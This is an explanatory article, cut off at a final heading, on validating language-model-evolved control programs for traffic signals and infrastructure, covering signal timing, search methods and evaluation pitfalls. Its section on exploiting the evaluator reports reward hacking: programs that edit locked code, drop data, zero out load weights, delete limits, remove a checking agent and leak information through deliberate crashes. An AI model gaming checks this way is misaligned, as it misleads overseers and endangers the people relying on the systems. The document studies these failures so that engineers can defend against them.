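# Validating control programs evolved by language models before use in traffic signals and other infrastructure

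## What an evolved control program is and what it would control

A control program is software that reads measurements from a physical system and decides what the system does next, such as which approach to a junction gets a green light, how much current a car charger draws, or how hard a rolling mill squeezes a slab of steel. Engineers normally write these programs by hand. An evolved control program comes from a search in which a large language model, an AI system that writes text and code, repeatedly edits a starting program. A simulator runs each version, and the search keeps those that score best. When the search ends, the code is fixed and no longer needs the language model. It is an ordinary program that could run on the computer in a roadside cabinet or a plant control room.

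Validation is meant to establish whether that program is fit to install. The score alone cannot show this, because the simulator may misrepresent real traffic or the code may contain a fault that appears only in an untested case. Traffic signals have more published evidence than other infrastructure, so this section starts with how a signal works.

### How a signalised intersection works

Traffic engineers divide the flow through a junction into movements, such as northbound through traffic or the left turn from the east. A phase is a set of movements that do not conflict, so they can have a green light at the same time. (In US manuals, "phase" means a smaller timing unit, and compatible phases can run at the same time.) A simple four-arm junction might have four phases: north–south through, north–south left, east–west through and east–west left. The cycle length is the time the signal takes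 to serve every phase once.

Changing from one phase to the next takes time. Yellow warns drivers that their green is ending, and a short red clearance interval, commonly called all-red, lets vehicles already in the junction leave before the cross traffic starts. The first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second, gives a formula for both. The yellow allows about one second for the driver to react plus the time needed to brake, and the red clearance allows time to cross the junction. At 30 mph on a level road, with a junction 70 feet wide, that comes to 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 seconds of red. Neither interval depends on how busy the road is, which is a good reason not to let any search for shorter queues change them.

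Each phase also has a minimum green time. The manual lists 7 to 15 seconds as typical for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less. It warns that too short a minimum raises the risk of rear-end crashes, because drivers do not expect the light to change so soon. Pedestrians may need much longer. A 60-foot crossing takes 17 seconds at 3.5 feet per second, in addition to about 7 seconds of walk signal.

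Fixed-time control sets the cycle length and green times according to a plan that an engineer prepared from traffic counts. According to FHWA's handbook, most fixed-time signals hold several plans for different times of day. They need no sensors, so sensor failures can't disrupt them, but they can't respond to unusual traffic. Actuated control uses detectors, such as cameras or wire loops in the road surface, and lengthens or ends each green according to the vehicles they register. A failed detector normally reports a waiting vehicle all the time, so its phase runs to the maximum green in every cycle. Adaptive control calculates the timing from traffic measurements while the signal is running. The second edition of the handbook, National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, defines it as an advanced system that does not use time-of-day plans.

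### Webster's formula and max-pressure control

Anyone writing a fixed-time plan has to pick a cycle length. A short cycle spends a large share of every hour on yellow and red clearance, and a long one makes people sit through other people's greens. In 1958 F. V. Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory published a formula for the compromise:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

C is the cycle length in seconds. L is the lost time, the seconds in each cycle when no movement is effectively using the junction. Y measures how loaded the junction is. It is the sum, over all phases, of each phase's critical (most demanding) flow divided by the flow that could pass if the light stayed green.

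Suppose there are four phases, each followed by 3 seconds of yellow and 1 second of all-red, so that L is 16. If the flow ratios are 0.25, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, then Y is 0.60 and C = (24 + 5) / 0.40 = 72.5 seconds. Subtracting the lost time leaves 56.5 seconds of green, which Webster's method divides in proportion to the flow ratios, giving the phases about 23.5, 9.4, 14.1 and 9.4 seconds.

Those greens may not be usable. *EvolveSignal* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) evolved a fixed-time program for one simulated junction with the same yellow and all-red times. That junction requires at least 20 seconds for each through phase and 15 for each left turn. With the lost time, these minimums add up to 86 seconds. A working signal program therefore combines Webster's formula with bounds and corrections that somebody had to choose. An evolutionary search can try many variations of them.

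Max-pressure control, which Pravin Varaiya published in 2013, does not use a fixed plan. At each decision, the controller calculates a pressure for each phase by subtracting the queue downstream of the junction from the queue upstream, then gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. If north–south has 12 cars waiting and 3 on the road beyond, its pressure is 9. If east–west has 14 waiting but 10 already queued beyond, its pressure is 4, so north–south goes first despite its shorter queue. *EvoSignal* (2026), a study that evolved adaptive programs for whole road networks, notes that the rule has a stability guarantee under its modelling assumptions, which means roughly that queues do not grow without limit. This guarantee applies to the network as a whole, and the basic rule ignores how long anyone has waited, so a single car on a side street can wait a long time.

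### Three places to put AI in a controller

The older AI approach is reinforcement learning. A neural network controls signals in simulated traffic, receives a reward when queues or delays fall, and adjusts its weights by trial and error. The trained network then chooses the phases. Such controllers have done well in simulation, but the rule they follow is spread across the weights, so an engineer cannot read it or correct one line of it. An unfamiliar road network may also require more training.

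A second approach uses a language model while the signal runs. *LLMLight* (2023) describes the traffic to the model in words and has it choose each next phase. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, trained a small language model for the same job. It writes out its reasoning before each choice, using 437 tokens (word fragments) on average, and takes just under two seconds on a server with a graphics processor. The written reasoning is not the decision rule, and nothing ensures that it describes the rule faithfully. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes direct real-time control by a language model as problematic for a task this sensitive to safety and timing, and gives the model an advisory role, with a filter on unsafe actions. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, likewise places the best trade-off between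 guarantees and capability in designs where an already certified controller stays in charge and the language model only adjusts its parameters within limits.

The language model does its work offline, before an evolved program is installed, and the program then runs without it. The signal timings may still change, even though the code does not. Wang and colleagues' program turns hourly traffic volumes into a fixed plan, whereas the programs in *EvoSignal* check current queues every 30 seconds and compute a priority for each of four phases from factors such as pressure, approaching vehicles and the time since the phase last ran.

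An evolved program runs fast, and the junction needs neither a graphics processor nor a link to a remote server, each of which can fail. Speed is probably the least important of these three advantages for signals. An ordinary processor can score four phases in microseconds, but a signal that decides every 30 seconds could wait two seconds for an answer.

Repeatability is more useful to a tester. Deterministic code produces the same command whenever the measurements and stored history are the same, so an engineer can replay a fault and check that a repair works. Testers do need to track the stored history, because a program that stores past phases can behave differently in two situations that look identical from the road.

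People can also read an evolved program's code. Wang and colleagues' best program raised their combined score for delays and stops by 21.5 percent over a hand-written version of Webster's method. The hand-written program capped the cycle at 130 seconds, while the evolved one allows 240. Making only that change to the original raises the score by 15.6 percent. The test traffic was heavy, with Y between 0.865 and 0.872, and for those values Webster's formula gives cycles of about 215 to 227 seconds. Much of the gain therefore came from removing a limit that had kept the program from using the cycle lengths the formula gave. A traffic engineer who reads the code can judge whether there was a good reason for that limit, such as how long pedestrians are willing to wait. If the same improvement had come from a neural network, the engineer would have had no line of code showing the change.

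The program can still be wrong. The search selects programs that score well on the conditions it tried, and readers can miss errors even in readable code.

### Dangerous commands and poor service

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure people or do serious damage. A traffic signal controller can fail this way by giving green to two conflicting movements at once, or by showing a yellow too short for drivers to stop. In a power network, a controller can send a command that overloads a cable or transformer, or pushes the voltage beyond what connected equipment can withstand. In a steel mill, it can set a rolling pass that exceeds the force or torque the machine can take.

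A controller can provide very poor service without ever issuing a dangerous command. A queue may not clear when it should, a car may still be uncharged in the morning, or a slab may come out late. These failures waste money and frustrate people. Assessing service requires different evidence from assessing safety. An average over a test is a reasonable starting point for measuring delay, but it is a poor measure of danger because even one dangerous command may be too many.

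Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) give an example of each from a single evolved program in *From Language Models to Control Policies*. They had a language model write controllers for a physics simulation of hot steel rolling, in which a mill thins a heated slab over a series of passes. The best program scored 55.5 under the conditions used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller. They also proved three safety properties for all 174 programs they examined, including that none would roll a slab thinner than its target.

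The best program stalled on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, it had to reduce a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. When the slab reached 5.400015 mm, 3.400015 mm remained to be removed, but the largest reduction allowed at that point was 3.4 mm. The instruction to finish the slab applied only if the remainder was within that limit, so another part of the code requested a pass of 0.5 mm instead. The simulated mill ignores passes under 1 mm, so the slab didn't change and the program repeated the request until time ran out. Every proved safety property held throughout, but a controller that does nothing would also satisfy most safety properties.

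That was poor service. More worryingly for use on real machinery, the same program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, against 4 for the hand-written controller. The score penalised such passes but did not forbid them, and the proofs covered the program's commands, not the resulting forces.

In the traffic studies, the evolved code has much less power to do harm. The programs in *EvoSignal* can only choose among four phases, each conflict-free by construction, and the simulator inserts five seconds of yellow at every change regardless of what the program computes. Wang and colleagues keep the yellow and all-red times as constants outside the code that the language model may edit. With these limits, the more likely failure is that a traffic movement waits far too long. A long enough wait can also become dangerous, because a driver who decides the light is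 broken may go through on red, and an ambulance may be in the queue. Loss of service is even harder to separate from danger in a power network, since losing supply is itself dangerous for a hospital.

### How far the field has got

The published traffic results for evolved programs come from simulation. Wang and colleagues tested one junction under three patterns of heavy demand and found 20.1 percent less delay and 47.1 percent fewer stops than with their Webster program. *EvoSignal* covers larger networks, with 12 junctions in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou, and uses real road layouts and demand profiles from public benchmarks. Across five scenarios, its default program cut waiting time by 16.8 to 49.2 percent compared with the best of 12 other controllers in each. Travel time changed far less. In the scenario used for the search, the average trip took 277.7 seconds, compared with 281.6 under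 max-pressure control, and four of the 12 other controllers had shorter average trips than the evolved program.

Other kinds of AI already control signals on real streets. Zou and colleagues report that Traffic-R1 manages ten junctions in a large Chinese city, used by more than 55,000 drivers a day. Over six weeks they alternated it week by week with manual control, and the average queue in the evening peak fell from 34.5 to 31.3. Traffic-R1 was designed to make each decision live, but they judged fully online control infeasible in public infrastructure for regulatory and safety reasons. For routine traffic, the model instead drafts a timing plan from a forecast of the next day's flows, and experts at the traffic authority approve the plan before it takes effect. The model responds live only to incidents, and under supervision.

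Shanghai is working on a larger scale. In January 2026 the city's police said that an AI congestion model was running at 360 junctions and had raised average speeds by 12.9 percent (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle*, 2026). By the end of October, 1,800 junctions were planned. The announcement describes a model that learned from officers and signal engineers, but does not mention evolved code or explain how the gain was measured.

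Evolved code runs in production elsewhere, notably in Google's data centres, which use a scheduling rule found by the company's AlphaEvolve system. None of these public deployments controls street signals. *EvoSignal* (October 2026) discusses two earlier projects that evolve signal-control code, *EvolveSignal* and SignalClaw, and mentions no street trial of either. A city may have tried such a program without publishing the results.

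## How the search writes and selects a controller

To start a search, an engineer supplies a description of the control task, at least one initial program, and an evaluator that can run and score any candidate. The search then runs without human help. It may make a hundred edits or several thousand, and it returns the highest-scoring program it found.

### The loop

Stripped of detail, the procedure in *EvoSignal* looks like this:

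```
for each initial program:
    run it in the simulator and store it with its results

repeat 200 times:
    choose a parent and some reference programs from the database
    build a prompt: task, parent code, parent results, references
    ask the language model for an edit
    apply the edit to the parent, giving a child program
    if the child fails to run: record the failure and continue
    run the child in the simulator and compute its score
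    store the child, its parent's identity, its score and diagnostics

return the stored program with the highest score
```

The database stores working programs with their scores, parents and any other measurements from the evaluator. Many systems divide it into islands, which are separate populations that evolve in parallel and occasionally swap programs, so that descendants of one early success don't replace every other approach.

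A search that always picks the best program as the parent can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, while one that picks parents at random wastes effort on poor programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a compromise with an adjustable setting, α. The search ranks the programs by score and picks the one at rank r with probability proportional to 1/r^α. With three programs and α = 1, the best becomes the parent 55 percent of the time, the second 27 percent and the third 18 percent. Setting α to 0 gives all three an equal chance, and with a very large α the search almost always picks the best.

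The language model usually returns its changes as SEARCH/REPLACE edits. Each edit contains an exact copy of a passage from the parent's code and its replacement, and a script makes the substitution. Marker lines in the file enclose the part the model may change. If an edit touches anything outside them, ShinkaEvolve rejects it and prompts the model for another.

Some children crash or exceed the time limit, which leaves a failure record and no score. The rest control the simulated traffic, receive a score and enter the database as possible parents.

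The search can select a program from any iteration, not only the last. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 search runs of 100 iterations each on mathematics and programming-contest problems. The chain of edits from the starting program to the winner typically had only six steps in the mathematics runs and four in the contest runs, so most edits were not part of that chain.

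### From FunSearch to ShinkaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced this method in 2023 with FunSearch. A language model wrote single functions, and an automatic evaluator kept those that made progress on an open mathematical problem. The company's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the method to whole codebases. It uses a fast model to propose many ideas and a more powerful one to make fewer but better suggestions. AlphaEvolve's data-centre scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity.

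Within a week of that announcement, Asankhaya Sharma published *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open-source implementation. The company Sakana AI followed in September 2025 with ShinkaEvolve, which aims to need fewer evaluations. When a new program closely resembles an existing one, ShinkaEvolve uses a language model to check whether the difference matters before evaluating the program. It also sends more requests to whichever models have produced the largest gains. On the standard puzzle of packing 26 circles into a square, it beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 program evaluations, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands. Reducing the number of evaluations is useful in traffic work, where each one may require simulating an hour of traffic on a whole road network.

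### EvoSignal's modules, starting programs and score

*EvoSignal* takes its database and editing machinery from OpenEvolve and adds traffic-specific parts. Every controller has three functions that the language model may rewrite. The first turns raw traffic measurements into features such as pressure. The second gives each phase a base priority. The third can adjust that priority based on conditions elsewhere in the network. Fixed code then adds each phase's base priority and adjustment, clips extreme values, replaces invalid ones and selects the phase with the highest total.

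The search starts from 11 programs that the developers wrote with a language model's help. One combines pressure with waiting and approaching vehicles, another favours phases that have not run recently, and others borrow from Webster's method, corridor coordination and industrial feedback control. The names show only what inspired each program, so the "Webster-inspired" program can't replace Webster's method as a baseline. Over the next 200 iterations, a cheaper DeepSeek model writes about 70 percent of the edits and a stronger one writes the rest.

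The default score combines three measurements:

S = 0.4 / (1 + TT/100) + 0.3 / (1 + QL/100) + 0.3 / (1 + WT/50)

TT is the average travel time in seconds. QL is the average number of queued vehicles in the network. WT is how long, in seconds, the vehicles standing at any given moment have been stopped, averaged over the simulation. Higher scores are better. The winner of the default search had a TT of 277.74, a QL of 163.29 and a WT of 34.31, which give a score of 0.106 + 0.114 + 0.178 = 0.398. Near those values, cutting WT by one second raises the score about seven and a half times as much as cutting TT by one second, even though TT has the largest weight. As this difference would suggest, the winner improved WT far more than TT.

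A single number ranks programs but gives the language model little information about what to fix. So after each simulation, a fixed-rule script compares the queue for each phase with how often that phase ran, counts the phase changes, and looks for the worst junctions and the worst quarter of the hour. For one program, it found a phase change at 95.5 percent of decisions. Each change takes 5 seconds of yellow out of every 30, so the network was losing nearly a sixth of its time. The next edit added a different pressure measure and information about downstream traffic. Neither is an obvious way to reduce switching, but all three metrics improved, with travel time falling from 286.5 to 280.7 seconds.

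The prompt also includes programs from an archive of trade-offs, which holds the 50 most recently evaluated programs, each with its results and a summary written by a language model. The prompt includes up to eight non-dominated programs, meaning that no other program in the archive does at least as well on all three metrics and better on at least one, and up to five recent programs from the rest. The archive is a source of ideas for new programs, but the search still selects the winner by the single score.

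### How the winning program came about

The default winner began as the initial program that favours neglected phases. *EvoSignal* describes three substantial revisions, at iterations 35, 130 and 144. The first added pressure, demand and downstream traffic. The later two changed the weights on waiting and approaching vehicles, and gave a larger bonus to phases that had gone a long time without green while a queue built up. Compared with that initial program, the winner cut travel time by 2.24 percent, queues by 5.52 percent and waiting time by 7.91 percent.

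Iteration 130 improved travel time and queues but worsened waiting time, and the score fell. Its changes still contributed to the winning program, because the database keeps programs that are not the best and sometimes selects them as parents. A search may need to go through a worse program to reach a better one. This matters to a validator because a rule in the final code may have come from a step that lowered the score.

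The highest score came at iteration 156, from code identical to that of iteration 144. None of the remaining 44 iterations scored higher. Identical code ought to score the same in a repeatable simulation, so a validator with access to the records should compare those two scores. Any difference would mean that something besides the program affects the score.

In the search runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, about 30 percent of the lines that edits added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. They also took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program and resubmitted each one ten times. The resulting programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76 percent of the original's. An agency therefore has to archive the winning program, because the saved prompts will not reproduce it.

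### Searches in smaller languages

Earlier methods produced readable signal programs by restricting what the search could write. *π-Light* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a small language in which an instruction can add a vehicle count to a lane's priority or subtract one, possibly after multiplying the count by a constant. Conditions compare a count with a constant. A program can have at most six elements in sequence and two levels of nesting, and it can't multiply one measurement by another. The search starts from an empty program and adds one piece at a time. Monte Carlo tree search chooses where to continue, favouring programs that have scored well and those it has rarely visited. A separate routine tunes the constants.

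The best program for one Hangzhou junction has four lines. It calculates a priority by adding the number of vehicles waiting on the incoming lane to the number within 150 metres of the junction. If the outgoing lane holds more than 12 vehicles, it subtracts the number on that lane. With 6 vehicles waiting and 9 within 150 metres, the priority is 15 when the outgoing lane holds 12 vehicles and 2 when it holds 13. An engineer can find that jump in a minute and ask whether a detector that miscounts by one vehicle could make the signal switch back and forth between phases.

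*Grammatical Evolution for automatic design of actuated traffic signal control plans* (Keblawi and Toledo, 2025) represents a plan as a string of whole numbers. A grammar, a set of rules for building valid plans, turns the numbers into phases, green times and detector positions. For example, if the junction has 30 possible phases and the first number is 242, the plan begins with phase 2 on the list, because 242 divided by 30 leaves a remainder of 2. The search mixes and mutates the numbers without a language model. No phase on the list gives conflicting movements green together, so no string can produce a plan that does. A screening step then heavily penalises plans that leave out a movement or a crosswalk.

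For a junction in Haifa, the search ran 80 generations of 400 plans, with ten simulations per plan, in about 18 hours. Keblawi and Toledo then tested the winning plan in a different simulator. Average delay per person was 29.8 seconds, down from 39.8 under the existing plan. This is stronger evidence than the search score alone, because a plan that exploits a quirk of one simulator may well fail in another.

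A grammar enforces only the constraints written into it. In Keblawi and Toledo's worked example, the grammar allows a phase's minimum green to be anything from 0 to 19 seconds, and one of the decoded vehicle phases gets 4 seconds, which is below FHWA's typical range for major roads.

### What Python adds and takes away

Unrestricted Python lets a search find rules that the language in *π-Light* cannot express. The default winner in *EvoSignal* gives a neglected phase a bonus that grows with both its queue and the time since it last ran. π-Light's programs have no memory, so none of them can respond to how long a car has waited, a weakness they share with max-pressure control. Under the Hangzhou program, one car waiting alone on a side street gets a priority of 2 however long it has been there. This fault is easy to see in the program's four lines.

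A small language lets an engineer establish some properties of every program the search could return before the search begins. π-Light's language has no loops, so each decision takes a limited number of steps, and its programs store nothing that could affect a later decision. Python guarantees neither property, and an evolved Python function may contain an endless loop, an error on a branch that the search scenario never reached, or a variable that carries over unnoticed from one decision to the next. An engineer using Python therefore has to do most of the checking after the search, on the particular program it selected.

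EvoSignal's programs also write features to a store that controllers at other junctions can read. The junctions update one after another, so a controller may combine its own current counts with a neighbour's older ones. A tester who replays one junction's sensor log without the store's contents may get different commands from those the junction issued.

The fixed code around the three functions restores some of the lost assurance because it restricts every program to the four conflict-free phases. But it doesn't ensure that every phase eventually gets a turn.

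### The winner has the highest of many noisy scores

A search that picks the best of about 200 scores tends to return a controller whose score was partly luck. The search scenario is one particular hour of traffic, and a slightly different hour would give different scores. This kind of luck can occur even when the simulator adds no randomness. *Evolutionary Discovery of Heuristic Policies for Traffic Signal Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which evolved programs in the same simulator as EvoSignal, lists no variation between repeated runs of fixed-time or max-pressure control.

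Gu and colleagues made nine extra versions of each traffic file, shifting every vehicle's departure by up to 60 seconds. Under max-pressure control, the standard deviation of average travel time across all ten versions was 1.7 seconds in Jinan and 22.8 seconds in Los Angeles.

Suppose 200 programs are equally good, and each one's measured travel time contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of one second. The program with the lowest measured time will look about 2.7 seconds faster than it is. Candidates in a real search share ancestors and tend to respond to the same traffic in similar ways, so the bias is probably smaller. Rerunning the winner on the same hour of traffic will not reveal the bias, because the rerun repeats the same error.

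Pelleriti and colleagues studied contest problems with private tests that the search has no access to. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems, meaning that they improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

### One edit can change several rules, and its explanation can be wrong

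*EvoSignal* reproduces much of the record of an edit from iteration 92. The parent program scored 0.3930. The diagnostic report showed that congestion peaked in the third quarter of the hour, and included a suggestion to make the priorities respond more strongly as the total queue grew. The archive described an earlier, simpler program that scored 0.3961. The language model did not follow the suggestion and copied the simpler program instead, giving the reason that the parent's extra complexity had lowered the score.

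Two of the edit's three parts removed features from the first module, and the third replaced the whole priority function. According to the model's description, the edit removed an adaptive weight, a penalty for congestion spilling back from downstream, a reward based on changes in waiting traffic, an urgency multiplier and a minimum-green rule. Travel time fell from 277.70 to 276.37 seconds, the average queue from 163.89 to 161.73 vehicles and waiting time from 36.52 to 35.64 seconds. The score rose to 0.3961, matching that of the archived program. Because the removals were made together, it isn't possible to tell from these results which one helped, or whether one did harm that the others outweighed. Edits that mix changes are common. Pelleriti and colleagues found two or more kinds of change in 67.4 percent of the edits they classified.

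The explanation was also wrong about one of the new rules. The language model described it as a maximum-green safeguard that lowers the current phase's priority after 6 steps, which would be three minutes because the controller makes a decision every 30 seconds. But the code compares 6 with the phase's elapsed time in seconds, which is at least 25 at every decision after the first, so the rule applies at all of those decisions. It multiplies the current phase's priority by 0.3, so the phase keeps its green only if its priority was more than about 3.3 times that of any other phase.

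A rule that looks like a limit on long greens constantly pushes the controller to change phase. The default winner has a weaker push of the same kind. All three metrics improved, so the score did not reveal the mistake. But if a roadside controller reported elapsed time in 30-second steps, the same code would hold greens longer than it did in any simulation.

*EvoSignal* warns that code may behave differently from its accompanying explanation, and proposes testing one change at a time while the rest of the program stays fixed. A validator can test this rule simply by correcting the unit, rerunning the scenarios and checking whether the gain remains.

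## Setting the score and the limits before the search

A search keeps the programs that raise the score, so anything the score leaves out can get worse without affecting which programs are kept. If the score has no term for pedestrians, a program can double their waiting time without being penalized. Writing the score is therefore the first safety decision in a project, and the team makes it before any evolved code exists. The team must also decide which limits no program may cross and which existing controller a new one must beat.

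Wang and colleagues used a system called EvolveSignal to evolve a fixed-time program. They published the scoring formula, the code of both programs and a test of each change, so their work is a good example of how the choice of score and limits affects the result.

### What the EvolveSignal score rewards

The simulated junction handles about 7,000 vehicles an hour in each of three search scenarios, which differ in where the traffic comes from. Each candidate program produces a timing plan for each scenario, and the open-source simulator SUMO runs that plan on three randomly generated half-hours of traffic. The score is

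S = 0.5 / (1 + d/100) + 0.5 / (1 + s)

where d is the average delay in seconds per vehicle and s is the average number of stops per vehicle. Over 300 iterations, delay fell from 91.79 to 73.31 seconds and stops from 1.19 to 0.63. Putting those averages into the formula gives:

- initial program: 0.2607 for delay + 0.2283 for stops = 0.4890
- evolved program: 0.2885 for delay + 0.3067 for stops = 0.5952

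The published scores, 0.4893 and 0.5946, probably reflect rounding and averaging across scenarios. Delay and stops have equal weights, but delay contributes 0.028 of the gain and stops contribute 0.078, about three quarters of the improvement.

The reason is that the score divides delay by 100 and stops by 1. With this scaling, removing 0.1 stops per vehicle at the initial program's values raises the score as much as removing 7.7 seconds of delay. At the evolved program's values, it has the same effect as removing 11.3 seconds. A team can work out these exchange rates on paper before the search starts and ask a traffic engineer whether they are acceptable.

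Changing the weights can change the winner considerably. In *EvoSignal*, the program that won under the default weights had longer average trips than four of the 12 other controllers. A second setting raised the weights on travel time and queues to 0.48 each and cut the weight on waiting from 0.3 to 0.04. It produced a program that beat all 12 on all three measures in the search scenario, including waiting time. One setting was run three times and the other twice, so luck may explain part of the difference.

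The definition of a measure needs the same scrutiny as its weight. EvoSignal averages waiting time over the vehicles standing at a given moment. If one car has waited 300 seconds on a side street and nobody else is waiting, the average is 300 seconds. If 29 other cars then stop and have each been standing for 5 seconds, the average drops to about 15 seconds, although the first car is still there. The queue term in the same score partly offsets this drop, but a separate figure for the longest wait would show the first car's delay directly.

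### Most of the gain came from lifting a cap

The evolved program differs from the initial one in five ways. Wang and colleagues removed each change from the evolved program in turn, and added three of the changes, one at a time, to the initial program.

| Change | Score without it (evolved program: 0.5946) | Score with it alone (initial program: 0.4893) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cycle raised from 130 to 240 s | 0.4812 | 0.5658 |
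| Right-turning traffic added to through demand | 0.5739 | 0.4782 |
| Shared lane counted as 0.5 of a through lane, down from 0.9 | 0.5769 | 0.4967 |
| Cycle lengthened if too short for the minimum greens | 0.5946 | – |
| Greens rescaled to fill the cycle exactly | 0.5898 | – |

Raising the cap alone produces 73 percent of the total gain. Without the higher cap, the other four changes together score slightly worse than the program the search started from.

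Each cycle loses 16 seconds to yellow and all-red, which is 12 percent of a 130-second cycle but under 7 percent of a 240-second one. Based on the initial program's estimates of demand and lane capacity, the junction runs at about 99 percent of capacity with a 130-second cycle and about 93 percent with a 240-second one. At 99 percent, queues barely clear and some drivers stop twice, which fits the average of 1.19 stops.

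The evolved program runs at exactly 240 seconds, its maximum cycle length, in all three scenarios. Webster's formula gives about 220 seconds for these volumes, which the old cap had cut short. But two of the program's other changes raise its estimate of how loaded the junction is, to 0.98 in two scenarios and just over 1 in the third. With those estimates, the formula gives more than 1,000 seconds or no usable answer, so the program uses its maximum. The language model chose that maximum, because the cap was in the part of the file that it could edit. Another program in the same search allowed cycles as short as 50 seconds, although the minimum greens and transitions need 86.

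### What the longer cycle costs other people

The EvolveSignal score has no term for pedestrians. A simple calculation gives an idea of what they might lose. Suppose people arrive at random and can start crossing during g seconds of each cycle of length C. A share (C − g)/C of them arrive at the wrong time, and those people wait (C − g)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the average wait over everyone:

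(C − g)² / (2C)

The US *Highway Capacity Manual* uses this formula for pedestrian delay. With g = 20 seconds, for example, the average wait is about 47 seconds for a 130-second cycle, 91 seconds for a 220-second cycle and 101 seconds for a 240-second cycle. These figures are calculated, not simulated, and a signal that keeps the walk symbol on throughout a long green would give shorter waits. According to the manual, pedestrians become impatient after about 30 seconds and are then likely to cross against the signal. The average wait already exceeds 30 seconds at the old cap, and exceeds it by much more at the new one.

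Adding pedestrian delay to the score probably wouldn't have changed the result at this junction. Cutting delay by 18.5 seconds for 7,000 vehicles an hour saves about 129,000 vehicle-seconds. Lengthening the cycle from 130 to 240 seconds adds about 54 seconds to each pedestrian's wait. If each car carries one person and every second counts equally, the longer cycle reduces total waiting unless more than about 2,400 people an hour cross on foot. If the agency is worried that people will step out on red, it needs a limit on cycle length or pedestrian wait that the search cannot exceed.

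Some drivers are also worse off. In the scenario dominated by north–south traffic, the evolved program's rules give the east–west left turn 15 seconds of green in every 240. A driver who just misses the green waits 225 seconds for the next one. Only about 170 of the 7,110 vehicles an hour make that turn, so their delay has little effect on the average.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

The 240-second cycle solves the problem as specified, but the specification was incomplete. Some evolved programs instead raise the score without doing the task at all, which researchers call reward hacking.

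In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve and similar tools to computer systems problems, such as scheduling cloud jobs. They concluded that the method is only as good as its evaluators, which have to capture the behaviour that matters and cover varied conditions. In one project they evolved a team of AI agents that write software. The score fell with each failure that an automatic reviewer found, including failures in checking the work. One search removed the agent that did the checking. On a separate benchmark, the resulting team completed 30 percent of its programming tasks, compared with 40 percent before any evolution and 53 percent after an earlier search.

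They also found that scheduling policies overfitted when the evaluator used only one pattern of availability for cheap cloud machines, doing worse on patterns not used in the evaluation. Something similar nearly happened in EvolveSignal, where the prompt gave the language model the scoring formula and a description of each scenario. One edit, which the search later discarded, assumed different lane capacities depending on the ratio of through to left-turning traffic. Its comments assign ratios above 3 to the second scenario and ratios below 0.8 to the third. If the code adds up vehicle volumes, as its variable names suggest, the ratio is above 6 in all three scenarios, so all three would take the same branch. The prompt may have misled the model, because it describes the third scenario as heavy on east–west through traffic and north–south left turns, while the published volumes show the reverse.

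The Berkeley group's follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes three blunter examples. One program was supposed to balance work across the parts of an AI model, and did so by giving zero weight to 97 percent of them. Another cut the cost of sending data between clouds by 90 percent by leaving some of the data unsent. A third deleted the variable that held a memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on. The last two were possible because the language model could rewrite whole files. Such exploits were less frequent and less subtle when it could edit only a marked block.

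The markers work only if the software enforces them. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for shrinking the memory in which a language model stores the text it has read. Each rule was supposed to keep only a limited number of entries. In two early runs, an edit deleted the few characters of code that selected the top entries, so the program kept everything and scored 95.6, the same as with no compression. After correction, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a full test.

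Poudel and colleagues then moved the selection code outside the editable block. The same fault reappeared in the supposedly locked code at iteration 1264 of a 1,500-iteration run. OpenEvolve 0.5.1, the version they used, did not reject edits outside the markers, and its standard prompt did not mention them. The false high score also caused the search to discard a legitimate program from iteration 1073. EvoSignal builds on an older OpenEvolve version, so anyone reusing this kind of setup should compare the locked code of the winning program with the original, character by character.

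Other work from 2026 suggests that this problem is routine. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and calls reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. One program redefined what the length of a list meant. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, traced apparently perfect scores to weak tests or faults in the scoring. An audit of 90 search runs in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) is more reassuring, since it found that no program read the hidden test data. In two runs, though, programs deliberately crashed to send information back through the error message. One program returned rankings this way for about 150 rules it had tested on its own made-up data.

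The documented exploits come from outside traffic control, but a signal evaluator can have similar flaws. If it averages only completed trips, a program can improve its score by holding slow vehicles until the simulation ends. If the controller and the scoring code share memory, an edit to the controller could change the recorded queues.

*Evo-Bench* (2026) keeps the scoring code and held-out data where the search cannot modify them. A signal team can do the same by running each controller in a separate process that receives sensor readings and returns a phase. The evaluator computes the score from the simulator's record of every vehicle, including those that have not finished their trips or could not enter the network.

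A second AI system can also look for exploits. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a separate agent to inspect each candidate and bars suspicious ones from becoming parents. This kind of review is worth adding to mechanical checks, but it shouldn't replace them. An AI critic reviewed each of the AlphaEvolve users' experiments before it started and caught many common loopholes, but programs still found others.

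### Constraints, score terms and reported measures

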